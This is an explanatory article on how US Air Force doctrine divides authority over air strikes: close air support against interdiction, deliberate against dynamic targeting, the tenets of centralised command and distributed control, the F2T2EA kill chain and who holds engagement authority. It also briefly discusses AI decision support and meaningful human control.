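# Who decides on an air strike: dynamic targeting, close air support and shared control of AI-assisted weapons

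## Close air support, dynamic targeting and the meanings of control

An air strike is an attack by aircraft on a target on the ground or at sea. Air forces plan many strikes days ahead, but they also attack targets that appear while the aircraft are already flying, such as a mortar team that opens fire on a patrol or a missile launcher that leaves its shelter. The decision to attack one of these targets usually involves several people. Commanders set the limits, intelligence staff identify the target, a controller may direct the aircraft, and a pilot or drone crew releases the weapon. Armed forces now give part of this work to software, including artificial intelligence (AI), which makes it even harder to say who decided on a strike and who should answer for it.

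Most of the published material is American, because the United States publishes much of its doctrine (official guidance on how its forces should fight) and some of its investigations. Practice elsewhere is often similar. NATO and partner countries have used the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-09.3, Close Air Support* (2014) as a basis for their own operations, though US and allied doctrine still differed in some ways when that edition came out.

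An invented case shows how several people can share the decision. A patrol comes under fire from a walled farm, and the captain in command radios for air support. A drone overhead sends video to a headquarters sixty kilometres away, where an analyst reports two men with a long tube on the roof. A duty officer there sends a jet that has been circling nearby on call. The captain wants the roof hit. A controller with the patrol describes the roof to the pilot, checks that the pilot is looking at the right one, and gives permission to release a bomb. The pilot releases it and kills the two men, who turn out to have been farmers with a length of drainpipe. Each of the five people involved made only part of the decision, though any of them could probably have prevented the deaths.

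### Two ways of sorting air strikes

The captain asked for close air support. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026), a set of one-page doctrine summaries, currently defines this as air action against hostile targets near friendly troops that needs "detailed integration" with those troops' fire and movement. The definition gives no distance in metres. The test is whether the pilot has to fit the attack around where the patrol is lying, where it will move next and whose artillery shells are crossing the same airspace. The captain is the supported commander, the ground commander whom the aircraft are there to help, and decides which targets matter most, what effect the attack should have and when it should come.

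Air interdiction is the other main kind of attack on an enemy's land forces. It is meant to divert, disrupt, delay or destroy the enemy's military potential before it can be used against friendly troops. It happens far enough from those troops that pilots need not coordinate each attack with them in detail, as when aircraft bomb a fuel convoy a hundred kilometres behind the front. (US manuals abbreviate air interdiction to "AI", which has nothing to do with artificial intelligence.) The distinction affects who decides on a strike. Under the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-03, Counterland Operations* (2020), permission to release weapons in close air support normally rests with the ground commander, who passes it to a controller, while an interdiction crew may hold that permission itself.

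Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in timing. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (November 2021), targeting is deliberate when staff find a target early enough to put it in the air tasking order, the daily order that assigns aircraft to missions. The order normally covers 24 hours and takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare, so a target that appears on the day itself is too late to be included. Dynamic targeting deals with these targets and with scheduled targets whose circumstances have changed. Buildings as well as vehicles can be dynamic targets. A building may be under surveillance for weeks and become a target only when a particular person walks in.

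One pair of terms concerns nearness to friendly troops and the other concerns timing, so all four combinations occur:

| | Target in the day's order | Target that missed the day's order |
|---|---|---|
| **Close air support** | A trench just ahead of a planned infantry assault | A roof from which gunmen are firing on a patrol |
| **Air interdiction** | A railway bridge far behind the front | A missile launcher that leaves its shelter, with no friendly troops nearby |

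Missions also change category in flight. Ground units may request close air support in advance or, as the captain did, on the spot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the captain's kind an immediate request, and air staff meet it with aircraft already on call or diverted from a scheduled mission. If nobody calls, jets waiting to give close air support may look for interdiction targets instead. An interdiction mission can also become close air support. In an example from the U.S. Air Force, special forces on the ground spot targets for aircraft on an interdiction mission. If the enemy discovers the team, the aircraft must suddenly defend it, and the mission becomes close air support, whatever its code in the order.

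Many dynamic strikes take place with no friendly troops nearby. In Libya in 2011, US and NATO aircraft attacked government ground forces when few or no US or NATO soldiers were in the country. The US Air Force's targeting doctrine quotes Major General Margaret Woodward, then the commander of US Air Forces Africa, who said afterwards that the ability "to rapidly find, fix and target the enemy" had been a game changer there.

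Some officers think the categories are poor. Brady (2020) argues that US and European doctrine wrongly forces every air attack on enemy military capabilities into either close air support or interdiction. The Air Force partly concedes this by keeping a generic label, "attack", for missions that do not clearly fit its definition of interdiction. Mark Odom, a retired US Army brigadier general who mentors units in training, is equally critical of the distinction between deliberate and dynamic targeting. In *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*, he reports that army divisions in large exercises uniformly drop their deliberate plan on the day and strike whatever they find. He also asks whether a planned target still counts as deliberate if an unplanned sensor finds it and an unplanned weapon hits it. Odom offers no counts, and part of his complaint is that divisions do not record which process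 produced which result. For working out who decided, the label matters less than whether somebody approved the particular attack before the aircraft took off or while it was in the air, which one can usually establish.

### Four meanings of "control"

"Control" is the most troublesome of these terms. People use it to mean at least four different things, and they can switch from one meaning to another during an argument without anybody noticing.

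To a military staff, control is an authority that one commander gives another. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) describes it as the authority that empowers a commander to employ forces for a mission. A general can therefore have control of a strike without knowing about it. "Centralised control" means that the headquarters of the air component commander, who leads the air forces in a campaign, keeps the authority to plan and direct operations. "Distributed control" means that the commander has delegated that authority to subordinate commanders.

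Soldiers and aircrew often use "control" in a more immediate sense, to mean a controller directing an aircraft's attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this terminal attack control and define it as the authority to control the manoeuvre of attacking aircraft and grant them weapons release clearance. A joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) usually exercises this authority, and the armed forces must train, certify and qualify JTACs for the job. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) sets the minimum standards for its own personnel. A soldier without the qualification may help a pilot find the target, for example by pointing a laser at it, but may not clear the aircraft to bomb it.

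U.S. Air Force doctrine treats this use of "control" as colloquial and calls the work "battle management", on the ground that control means authority, not the activity of directing forces. The distinction is less clear than it seems, because the Joint Chiefs define terminal attack control as an authority too. It is more useful to distinguish the two kinds of control by scope. A commander's control extends over forces and missions, and a controller's over the aircraft in one engagement.

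Engineers use "shared control" for a human and a machine carrying out one task together. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, review the idea for cars and note that no single definition holds across fields. In its tightest form the driver and the computer both act on the steering at the same moment, and the car obeys a weighted mixture:

vehicle input = λ × driver's input + (1 − λ) × computer's input

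Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. At 1 only the driver steers, at 0 only the computer does, and at 0.7 the driver's input has a weight of 70% and the computer's 30%. Designers can fix λ or let it vary, for instance when the driver seems to need help. In a looser form, the driver and computer divide the work. For example, the driver switches on adaptive cruise control to manage the speed and continues to steer.

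A decision to attack resembles the looser form much more than the tighter one, because a bomb is either released or not. Software can take over part of the job, such as keeping a camera on a moving truck or choosing which of forty vehicles goes to the top of an analyst's list, and leave the decision to fire to a person.

The remaining meaning is moral and legal. Diplomats, lawyers and ethicists use "meaningful human control" for the standard that humans must keep enough control over weapons to be responsible for their effects, though how much is enough is disputed. The other three meanings describe arrangements, which may or may not meet this standard.

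The invented strike on the farm shows that control in one of the four senses does not guarantee control in another. A commander held authority over the jet throughout, and the controller may have directed the attack without a procedural error. If software was steadying the drone's camera, it shared a task with the operator and did its part well. None of this settles whether the people involved knew enough about the two men to be responsible for killing them. An official who answers worries about autonomous weapons by saying that a commander always retains control is describing authority, when the question is whether the standard is met. The engineering evidence can be misapplied in a similar way. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which continuous sharing through the steering wheel worked better than abrupt switches between human and automatic driving. Those results are a good reason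 to design cars that way, but they are weak evidence about whether an officer and a targeting program choose targets better together.

### Sharing among people and sharing with software

Shared control of an air strike means that no single person or machine makes every decision leading to the strike. People may share control with one another, with software, or with both.

The farm case would count as shared control even without software. Real campaigns spread the work even more widely. According to Woodward, the Air Force Targeting Center, a support organisation based in the United States, developed about 75% of the targets for the American part of the Libyan campaign and supplied about three-quarters of the estimates of collateral damage, the expected harm to civilians and civilian property. A commander who approved a strike based on that material was relying on the judgements of people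 far away. The U.S. Air Force uses the idea of sharing more vaguely when it calls compliance with the rules of engagement, the orders that say when and within what limits forces may fight, a "shared responsibility" of the air commander's staff, subordinate command elements and aircrews. Sharing that duty is weaker than sharing a decision, since a pilot can be bound by the rules without having had any say in choosing the target.

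For software, the important distinction is between a decision support system and an autonomous weapon system. A decision support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a human to approve. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The same image-recognition program could be used in either. It is decision support when it draws a box round a truck on an analyst's screen, and part of an autonomous weapon when it runs in a munition that circles over a valley and dives on any matching truck.

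This does not depend on how sophisticated the program is. The U.S. Air Force's summary of its 2025 doctrine note on AI separates automation (simple, repetitive tasks) from autonomy (more complex, rules-based ones). That sorts software by the difficulty of its task, but a very complex program may still only advise. The division Wang and colleagues use for driver assistance fits better. Some systems improve what the human perceives, others suggest an action, and others carry it out. Enhancing a drone's video and recommending a target are both decision support. Autonomous weapons belong in the third group, but so do uncontroversial systems such as an autopilot that holds a jet level.

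The definition of decision support is weak because it requires a human to approve but does not require that person to know anything in particular or to look for any length of time. An officer who approved every recommendation unread would still be using a decision support system. The U.S. Air Force describes its approach as human-machine teaming, which is supposed to combine human intuition with the machine's speed without fully replacing human judgement. This is a statement of intent, and evidence is needed to show how the sharing works in a busy headquarters.

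### Three questions to ask of a strike

For any strike, it helps to ask who identified the target, who approved the attack, and who could still stop it, instead of asking who had "control".

For US forces, identifying a target means reaching "positive identification", a reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a lawful military target. They do this by looking, by analysing electronic signals, or by using equipment that tells friend from foe. At the farm, the analyst saw a tube, and everybody after that worked from the analyst's report. If software had marked the tube as a weapon, the software would have been part of the identification, and it would matter what the analyst did to check the software's label.

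A strike often needs two kinds of approval. Engagement authority is the delegated power to order or approve an attack on a target. Weapons release clearance is the controller's permission for an aircraft to release weapons, either on one attack or within set limits. The captain approved the attack on the roof, and the controller gave the clearance. The duty officer approved only the use of the jet, though outsiders can mistake that for approval of the strike.

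More people usually have the power to stop an attack than to start one. In US practice, a joint fires observer, a trained soldier who assists the controller, cannot clear an aircraft to attack but may call an abort at any time to prevent friendly fire or for flight safety. The pilot over the farm could have held the bomb. The analyst could have objected, but only to effect if someone on the radio was listening. A person can stop an autonomous weapon's attack only if its designers included a link for calling it off and someone is watching closely enough to use it.

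## How US Air Force doctrine divides command, control and execution

For over 45 years the US Air Force's tenet for running an air war was "centralised control, decentralised execution". One headquarters decided how to use the aircraft across a theatre of war, while aircrews and the commanders nearest the fighting decided how to carry out their missions. In 2021 the Air Force replaced this tenet with centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. The new wording matters most when a unit loses contact with headquarters and somebody has to decide what it may attack.

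### Why airmen wanted one headquarters

The old tenet grew out of the Second World War, when airmen objected to "penny packeting", or sharing out aircraft in small groups among separate commanders. Mulgund explains in *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower* that these airmen feared several chains of command would dilute the force. Aircraft are scarce and can fly a long way. If a ground commander in a quiet sector has twenty of them, they may sit idle while troops 300 kilometres away are losing a battle. A single air commander can send all twenty to help.

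Decentralised execution became a principle later, as a way to respond to local conditions that headquarters cannot see. *Distributed Control* (Coleman, 2023), a paper for the airpower think tank the Mitchell Institute, dates the full phrase to Air Force doctrine of 1975.

The Air Force uses Linebacker II, the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, as a cautionary example. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023), planners in Nebraska sent B-52 bombers towards Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude on successive attacks. Crews knew these orders were contributing to losses, but headquarters would not take their advice. The North Vietnamese shot down or damaged 24 of the bombers.

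### What happened in four wars

In *Command in Air War*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kometer (2005) examined how far commanders followed the tenet in four wars: Iraq in 1991 (Desert Storm), Kosovo in 1999 (Allied Force), Afghanistan from 2001 (Enduring Freedom), and the 2003 invasion of Iraq (Iraqi Freedom).

Practice came closest to the tenet in Desert Storm, partly because headquarters had little choice. Even units with their own computer terminals needed more than 12 hours to download and print the air tasking order, and helicopters had to carry it to the Navy. Lieutenant General Charles Horner, the air commander, also did not want headquarters directing missions in progress. The plan was to send a new flight over the Iraqi army every seven minutes and let the crews find targets. Headquarters made an exception for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers.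 On 14 February, a launch warning reached headquarters at 11:46. At 12:04, the crew of a radar aircraft replied that they would divert four F-16s, whose scheduled target was about 20 minutes from the launch site. The coalition failed to find and destroy the mobile launchers.

During the Kosovo war, political leaders ruled out ground troops and approved many targets themselves, and headquarters became much more involved in the aircrews' work. Headquarters staff approved attacks on Serbian forces in southern Kosovo, usually with only a pilot's description over the radio. Occasionally they knew more than the pilots. On 11 May 1999, controllers aboard a relay aircraft told two A-10 pilots to attack a permanent building, although the rules of engagement then forbade this, and later a barn with armoured vehicles inside. The pilots complied warily. They learned only afterwards that the directions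 came from headquarters, where staff had video from a drone.

General Tommy Franks, the overall commander in Afghanistan, kept authority over targets at his own level, but this did not give him firm control of the fighting. When Operation Anaconda, a large ground battle, began in March 2002, nobody had set up the usual posts between headquarters and the front line to allot aircraft and enforce procedures. Three agencies directed the crew of one AC-130 gunship, and none of them knew the whole situation.

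Franks delegated more authority in Iraq in 2003, including over some urgent targets. Even so, F-16 pilots circling with bombs but no assigned target began radioing around to ask whether anyone needed them. When they found a target, they asked headquarters for permission and were usually told to stand by, then waited 15 to 20 minutes.

Kometer attributes the pattern mainly to politics. The more detailed the limits political leaders set, the more tightly the theatre commander held authority and the less the air component coordinated with other forces. Technology also encouraged central control, because only the air operations centre (AOC), the headquarters from which the air component commander plans and directs air operations, could assemble a full picture of the battle. Four wars are a small sample, and Kometer concedes that Afghanistan and Iraq were too different to prove that Franks's changes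 made the difference.

The thesis also records a change that the old tenet did not describe. Crews had once carried out a whole attack, from finding the target to bombing it, but by 2003 they often did only the last steps. People on different continents were already sharing the work of a strike, without AI. Analysts in Nevada searched drone imagery of Iraq and sent what they found to the AOC, whose staff passed it to aircraft by data link. On 3 April 2003, one F-15E crew received a target as a yellow tank symbol on a cockpit display, the best symbol the staff could find for it. The crew used their own infrared sensor, saw a large group of self-propelled guns, and bombed them.

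Kometer concluded that the old tenet was still excellent "as a bumper sticker" but too imprecise as guidance. The U.S. Air Force has since conceded much of this point. It writes in its mission command doctrine that it kept praising decentralisation for decades while many parts of the service "deeply embraced centralization".

### The threat behind the new tenet

In Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya, no enemy seriously challenged American communications, so a commander could rely on one large headquarters. In *Resilient Command and Control*, Hostage and Broadwell (2014) warned that a sophisticated enemy would attack both the networks and the leadership, and proposed the three-part tenet that the Air Force adopted seven years later. Hostage had been the air component commander for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and had practised working with limited communications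 there.

Coleman questions the old tenet by asking what happens if decentralised execution "is disconnected from centralized control". Under the old wording, a unit cut off from headquarters had permission to carry out its orders but no clear permission to write new ones. Distributed control is supposed to fill this gap.

The Air Force presents the three parts as its way of practising mission command, a philosophy of leadership in which a commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. They divide the work as follows:

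| | Who holds the authority | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **Centralised command** | The air component commander | Overall responsibility for the air effort, including what to delegate |
| **Distributed control** | A subordinate commander, such as the head of a wing | Planning and running an assigned operation |
| **Decentralised execution** | The people carrying out a mission, acting on a superior's authority | Adapting the assigned tasks to achieve the commander's purpose |

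### What the 2025 publication delegates

The U.S. Air Force's January 2025 publication on command and control gives the fullest account of distributed control. *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (Galey, 2026), another Mitchell Institute paper, still based its argument on this doctrine in July 2026.

The Air Force defines distributed control as the air component commander passing authority to subordinate commanders so that they can plan, prepare, execute and assess an assigned operation. A wing commander with this authority can choose the next day's targets, match aircraft to them, change the plan during the day and judge the results, within the limits of the order. A commander may have distributed control of one operation but not of another.

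The air component commander can keep all control at the theatre AOC or delegate it to one or more levels below, perhaps to a task force and then to individual wings. How far the commander delegates depends on how badly the enemy is disrupting operations and whether the lower levels have the staff and equipment to do the work. Good communications favour keeping authority at the top. The U.S. Air Force hopes to make distributed control standard one day, but in 2025 it still preferred centralised control through the AOC and used distributed control only "on a conditional basis".

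Conditions-based authorities are the main tool for moving along the continuum in a crisis. In an approved plan, a commander authorizes a subordinate to take certain actions if a stated event occurs, often for a limited time. Judging how much authority to delegate is difficult. The Air Force warns that a subordinate with too little authority may be tempted to exceed it, while one with too much may cause chaotic, uncoordinated operations.

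Distributed control and decentralised execution both let subordinates make decisions, but they differ in whose operation it is. A wing commander with distributed control can decide whether to launch a raid. Under decentralised execution, a mission commander who leads forty aircraft on a raid may choose the route and change the plan in flight, but has no command over the squadrons involved and acts for the air component commander throughout.

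The U.S. Air Force warns that a controller managing close air support is not exercising "control" as the tenet uses the word. Even when the Air Force prefers centralised control, a sergeant on a hillside, rather than a general in the AOC, may clear each bomb dropped near friendly troops. This applies to the most centralised arrangement as well as the most distributed one.

A person can also order an attack without having "control" in this sense. The air component commander may delegate engagement authority to a radar post or an airborne radar crew, who remain battle managers even with that authority.

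### A wing that loses contact

Suppose that a fighter wing on an island has orders to keep a strait open for convoys, and loses contact with the AOC at 02:00. The air component commander has already authorized the wing's commander to plan and launch new missions for up to three days if contact is lost for six hours. These missions may attack only enemy warships and anti-ship missile launchers inside a marked area. The air component commander still decides on attacks on enemy headquarters and on anything outside the area.

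Missions already in the day's air tasking order can go ahead, and their crews can adapt to what they find. At 05:00 a drone crew spots a missile launcher that is not in the order. The six hours have not passed, so the wing commander may not launch a new mission against it. A flight already in the air with orders to hunt launchers may attack it, because that is decentralised execution. From 08:00 the wing commander may send aircraft after any launcher in the area. The rules of engagement and the need for positive identification still apply.

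At 11:00 the staff find another launcher ten kilometres outside the area, apparently preparing to fire on a convoy. An attack would serve the order's purpose but exceed its limits. The U.S. Air Force encourages "disciplined initiative" when orders no longer fit the situation, but it also rules out using mission command to claim new authority. On a strict reading, the wing commander has to leave the launcher alone. A good officer might attack it anyway, and the Air Force warns that superiors who delegate too little create this temptation.

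If the loss of contact with headquarters lasts, Hostage and Broadwell suggest working through a series of air tasking orders that headquarters prepared in advance to cover several days. These orders would suit bridges and runways better than launchers, which move.

The wing may also lack the means to use its authority. The U.S. Air Force admits that its lower levels do not have the resources to run separate command processes, and it is developing smaller operations centres for them. A wing that lost its link to distant support, such as the American targeting centre that helped in the Libyan campaign, would have to identify targets and estimate harm to civilians using only the analysts on its base.

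The Air Force's favourite precedent does not settle whether this would work. In the 1991 Gulf War, Brigadier General Lee Downer's wing in Turkey received three broad tasks in northern Iraq, wrote its own air tasking order and flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day. But it had its own planning staff, tankers and reconnaissance aircraft, and it planned attacks four to seven days ahead. The main air headquarters could still give it specific missions, and occasionally did. The case shows that a well-equipped wing can run its own part of a war while in contact with headquarters. General George Kenney's air task forces in the Pacific in the Second World War are a closer match, because poor communications were part of the reason he delegated detailed planning to them.

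### Arguments over how far to distribute

Keeping authority at a high level can cause harmful delays. The U.S. Air Force cites a close air support mission near Bihac, in Bosnia, on 12 March 1994, when Bosnian Serb artillery was firing on French troops of the United Nations force. Two A-10s arrived within minutes of the request. The UN Secretary-General's special representative then took several hours to decide whether to authorise an attack, while trying to reach a political solution, and many French soldiers were injured. Approval came at midnight, but the mission was cancelled because of bad weather, communications problems and difficulty finding the targets a second time. The delay did harm, but the case is weak support for distributed control because the decision belonged to a UN official, and an air commander cannot delegate an authority that somebody else holds.

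Coleman argues on more practical grounds that a single headquarters gives the enemy a single target, and that spreading staff and functions across several places removes it. He admits that this takes more people or more systems and may cost more, and that the Air Force has no extra money for it. He also argues that units have to work this way every day, since they have no time to reorganise each time communications fail. The Air Force prefers centralised control in normal conditions, which comes close to treating distribution as the back-up plan he warns against. I find no answer to this in the doctrine beyond exercises and planning.

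The advocates use "control" to mean different things. Hostage and Broadwell would let the crew of a radar aircraft take over some control automatically after a set period of silence, and they count a flight leader's switch to an alternate target as distributed control. Coleman uses the word for directing bombers to strike a target. Under the 2025 definitions, all of these are battle management or decentralised execution. These differences could be dangerous when radio contact is lost and two officers each believe that a decision is theirs. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges in a footnote that it had no mechanisms to prevent people from misreading delegated authority. It recommends clear written orders, regular reviews, and having subordinates explain their orders back to the commander.

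Galey proposes sharing information as widely as possible while leaving most decisions to people near the fighting. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who found that small faults spread quickly through systems whose parts depend closely on one another. If every attack needs approval from above, one broken link can stop them all. Galey's model is the Battle of Britain in 1940, when radar stations and observers fed a common picture to the Royal Air Force's sector stations, which sent up fighters and guided them without waiting for London. The comparison is limited because information kept flowing in that battle. A wing that has lost contact also loses much of the shared picture and has to rely on what it already knew of the commander's purpose.

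Everyone in this debate would keep some decisions at headquarters. Galey would make exceptions for actions that carry a high risk of escalation, use extremely scarce equipment or have irreversible strategic consequences, but he warns planners against treating every target as exceptional. Mulgund goes further and includes high-value and time-sensitive targets among the cases that may need centralised execution. Many dynamic targets are time-sensitive, so commanders could adopt the new tenet in full and still keep some of the most urgent strike decisions at headquarters.

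### AI in the command system

The U.S. Air Force expects AI to help with both ends of the continuum. The 2025 publication describes software that would combine and analyse data for commanders, and recommends AI tools to support decentralised decisions. The Air Force's planned Advanced Battle Management System, a set of linked networks and programs, is meant to use AI to speed up the detection, identification and engagement of targets.

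Under this doctrine, control passes only between commanders, so software cannot hold it. A program that recommends targets is equipment, however much a commander relies on it. The Air Force asks commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", especially over the use of force, and to train with their machines so that they learn when to trust them. It does not specify what level is appropriate, or how much a wing commander should check before acting on a recommendation.

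AI could make delegation easier by giving a small staff on an island some of the analysis that now requires a large headquarters. It could equally encourage generals to intervene more, as better video and data links did over Kosovo. Kometer expected new information technology to strengthen the senior commander first and help push authority down only later. The Air Force describes its planned system as cloud-based, so the wing in the example may lose the software when it loses contact with headquarters, unless it has a copy that runs locally.

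## A target that appears during the day's operations: who approves the strike

Delegating control to a wing determines which commander may send aircraft out, but someone must still approve each attack. If the target was not in the day's order, that approval has to come while aircraft are already flying. In US practice, it may come from the commander of the whole campaign, a duty officer at headquarters, an officer aboard a radar aircraft or the pilot who drops the bomb.

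The U.S. Air Force's targeting publication sets out public rules on who approves such a strike. The rules described here come from the November 2021 edition, which the Air Force replaced with a revised one on 1 May 2026.

### The planning behind a scheduled strike

If aircraft are to bomb a railway bridge on Friday, planning starts on Monday or Tuesday, 72 to 96 hours ahead. The joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in the campaign, has already set the objectives. Analysts study how the bridge fits into the enemy's supply system, and intelligence agencies check the evidence about it. Other staff validate the target by confirming that an attack would still serve the objectives and comply with the law of war. They also consult the no-strike list, which names places that forces may not attack, and the restricted target list, which names places they may attack only within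 stated limits.

Staff then rank the bridge against other proposed targets and work out which weapons would bring it down. The joint force commander approves the ranked list, planners assign aircraft, and the order goes to the wings. *Support to Unit Level Targeting*, a U.S. Air Force instruction issued in June 2026, allows targeting specialists at a wing to adjust the choice of weapon, but they must send the change to the "target engagement authority" for validation before the mission. An air operations centre usually has about five daily orders in progress at once. While crews fly Friday's order, staff assess Thursday's and prepare the next three.

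Once the joint force commander has approved the planned missions, the air component commander passes engagement authority to the crews who will fly them, under the tenet of distributed control and decentralised execution. When the pilot reaches the bridge, he or she does not normally need further permission to bomb it, but must still follow the rules of engagement and the order's special instructions.

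A target that appears on Friday morning needs the same work. The U.S. Air Force holds that dynamic targeting differs from deliberate targeting in the timing of its steps, not their substance. The combat operations division, which runs the current day's order at the air operations centre, does this work. Its staff may have only minutes, so they do several tasks at once that planners would do in sequence.

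Striking a target that appears during the day's operations requires preparation. Intelligence staff predict where targets are likely to emerge. Planners keep some aircraft on call in the air and others on alert on the ground, and may arm fighters on defensive patrols with bombs. Commanders state in advance which kinds of target matter most and how much risk they will accept. The Air Force prefers a single team for all dynamic targets, because separate teams may not pass information to each other.

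### A missile launcher, from first sight to wreckage

The six steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen abbreviate them to F2T2EA and call them the kill chain. A hypothetical strike on a launcher shows what each step involves.

At 09:10 on Friday, the crew of an unarmed drone sees a long, eight-wheeled truck come out of a road tunnel. The drone is over this valley because intelligence staff marked it as a likely hiding place. To find a target, the crew and the analysts who share their video only have to establish that the truck meets the commander's criteria for a closer look. If they took it for a timber lorry, the attack would end here.

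To fix the target, the analysts must positively identify the truck as a launcher, locate it precisely enough for a weapon, and estimate how long it will stay in the open. The drone's view is poor, so a duty officer diverts a radar aircraft from another task. The air component commander sometimes has to approve such a diversion, but the combat operations staff can often decide it themselves. US forces recognise three levels of identification. They establish first whether a vehicle is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type it is and, when possible, what its crew intends. Here, no friendly unit has a vehicle on the road, the wheels and long tube match a known launcher, and the road leads to a site from which the enemy has fired before. If the truck could equally be a mobile crane, it has not been positively identified and the attack stops.

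From then on, somebody has to keep the launcher in view. At 09:25 it passes under a motorway junction and the analysts lose it for two minutes. They may have to fix it again, or even find it again, since the truck that emerges could be a different one. Analysts can also replay recorded video to trace the launcher back to the tunnel it came from, which may hold three more.

Most of the approval happens in the step airmen call "target", which can take longer than any other. Combat operations staff check the rules of engagement, the law of war, the no-strike and restricted lists, and the boundaries that keep friendly forces from firing on one another. They estimate the likely harm to civilians and compare the aircraft within reach by fuel, weapons, weather and exposure to enemy defences. They present the options to whoever holds engagement authority. For example, the best option might be a pair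 of F-16s that are eleven minutes away and on their way to bomb an ammunition depot.

Several people can stop or delay the attack at this point. A military lawyer may advise that the rules of engagement do not allow a strike so close to a row of houses. A liaison officer may know of a special forces team on the next ridge. The officer with engagement authority may decide that the depot matters more.

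At 09:41 that officer approves the strike. Staff confirm once more that the target is hostile and send the order to the F-16s, whose pilots must receive and understand it. The pilots then check the target with their sensors. If they see a fuel tanker, or children around the truck, they should hold their bombs and report what they see. The air operations centre monitors the attack and can still call it off by radio.

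After the strike, the drone crew looks at the wreckage, and analysts assess whether the attack had the effect the commander wanted. If the launcher has survived, they may recommend attacking again immediately. The assessment may prevent a second mistake, but it comes too late to prevent one with the first bomb.

### Which targets can take aircraft from other missions

Sending the F-16s after the launcher leaves the depot standing, at least for the day. Whether the staff may make that exchange depends on the launcher's category. The U.S. Air Force sorts dynamic targets into four, which all go through the same six steps and differ only in priority:

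| Category | What it means for the launcher |
|---|---|
| **Time-sensitive target** | The joint force commander has designated launchers as so important or dangerous that aircraft may leave other targets to attack them |
| **Component-critical target** | The commander of one component, such as the land forces, considers launchers crucial, but the joint force commander has not put them in the top category |
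| **Scheduled target whose status has changed** | The launcher was in the day's order, and something about it has changed since |
| **Other emerging target** | The launcher is worth attacking, but not at the expense of a higher-priority target |

If the launcher were in the last category and the depot ranked above it, the F-16s would continue to the depot and the staff would have to look for other aircraft without a more important task.

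The name of the top category, "time-sensitive target", is misleading because a target belongs to it only if the joint force commander (JFC) has designated it. An enemy headquarters that has stood in the same place for years may therefore qualify, while a lorry full of ammunition that will be gone in ten minutes does not qualify without that designation. The Air Force acknowledges that the name can confuse decisions about whether and how to strike, and some staffs have begun to write "JFC-critical target" for the important ones. European usage adds to the confusion. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, uses "time-sensitive" for any target with a limited window of opportunity, planned or not.

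The strike also depends on who controls the aircraft. The air component commander may redirect only aircraft under his or her operational or tactical control. If the nearest aircraft belong to another component whose commander has kept control of them, that commander must approve the diversion and can prevent the strike by refusing, even without having a view on the target.

### Who holds engagement authority

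For dynamic targets, the U.S. Air Force recommends giving engagement authority to the command post that has the best information or awareness of the situation and can talk directly to the people operating the weapons. Particular kinds of target have rules of their own:

| Kind of target | Who holds engagement authority |
|---|---|
| **Planned, in the day's order** | Normally the pilot or other weapon operator |
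| **Dynamic** | Preferably the command post with the best information and direct communications |
| **Dynamic and time-sensitive** | The joint force commander, who may delegate it to the air component commander, who may pass it down to the director of the air operations centre or the chief of combat operations |
| **Sensitive** | For certain targets, somebody above the joint force commander |

The general rule for dynamic targets is sensible but hard to apply when the best information and the best radio link are in different places. In the launcher case, the air operations centre has the drone's video, while the crew of the radar aircraft can talk to the pilots. Much the same happened over Kosovo in 1999, when headquarters had the video and a relay aircraft had the radio link to the pilots. The Air Force's answer is to share information more widely so that a post nearer the fighting knows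 enough to decide, but this depends on working data links.

A crew sent after an unplanned target may also need someone outside the air operations centre to declare them "cleared to target", because of doubts about identification or other restrictions. The clearance may come from the crew of a radar aircraft or, near friendly troops, from a controller on the ground such as a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC). The officer who approved the attack may never speak to the person who clears the aircraft.

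Headquarters can instead give the pilots conditional authority to attack. It might tell the F-16 pilots that they may strike if the launcher is at least 400 metres from any building and its missile is still on the truck. Headquarters sets the conditions, and the pilots judge whether the target meets them. This is quicker than asking for approval again each time the truck moves, but it leaves the hardest judgement to two pilots who are flying fast and have only just arrived.

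A target's sensitivity is separate from its priority. A target is sensitive if it exceeds national limits in the rules of engagement, if striking it could have bad political consequences, or if the commander judges that the likely harm to civilians, property or the environment exceeds a threshold for notifying national leaders. An unimportant truck could be sensitive if it is parked against the wall of an embassy. The United States has a separate approval and review process for sensitive targets, under a classified instruction.

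Britain also keeps some of these decisions in the capital. Tollast and colleagues explain that a British directive for each operation defines the permitted targets and who may take which decisions. Where an attack may kill civilians, someone authorised to accept that risk must do so. Officers can delegate many decisions, but ministers and senior officials decide on very sensitive targets themselves. A dynamic strike on one of these targets therefore needs a reliable connection from the defence ministry to the aircraft, and a minister who answers quickly. Otherwise the decision can take hours, as it did near Bihac in 1994 when a UN official had to decide whether to attack the guns.

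### Sharing responsibility for the rules of engagement

Engagement authority can be traced to one person, at least on paper, but responsibility for obeying the rules of engagement is spread more widely. In its guidance on preparing for dynamic strikes, the U.S. Air Force describes it as a "shared responsibility" of headquarters staff, subordinate commands and aircrews. The Air Force wants everyone involved in planning and execution to understand the rules clearly, and it wants clear guidance ready in advance so that crews can act quickly.

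This gives both the pilots and headquarters a reason to refuse a strike. The pilots over the launcher must still take account of children near the truck even if headquarters has approved the strike, and headquarters cannot send them after a doubtful target on the assumption that they will catch any error.

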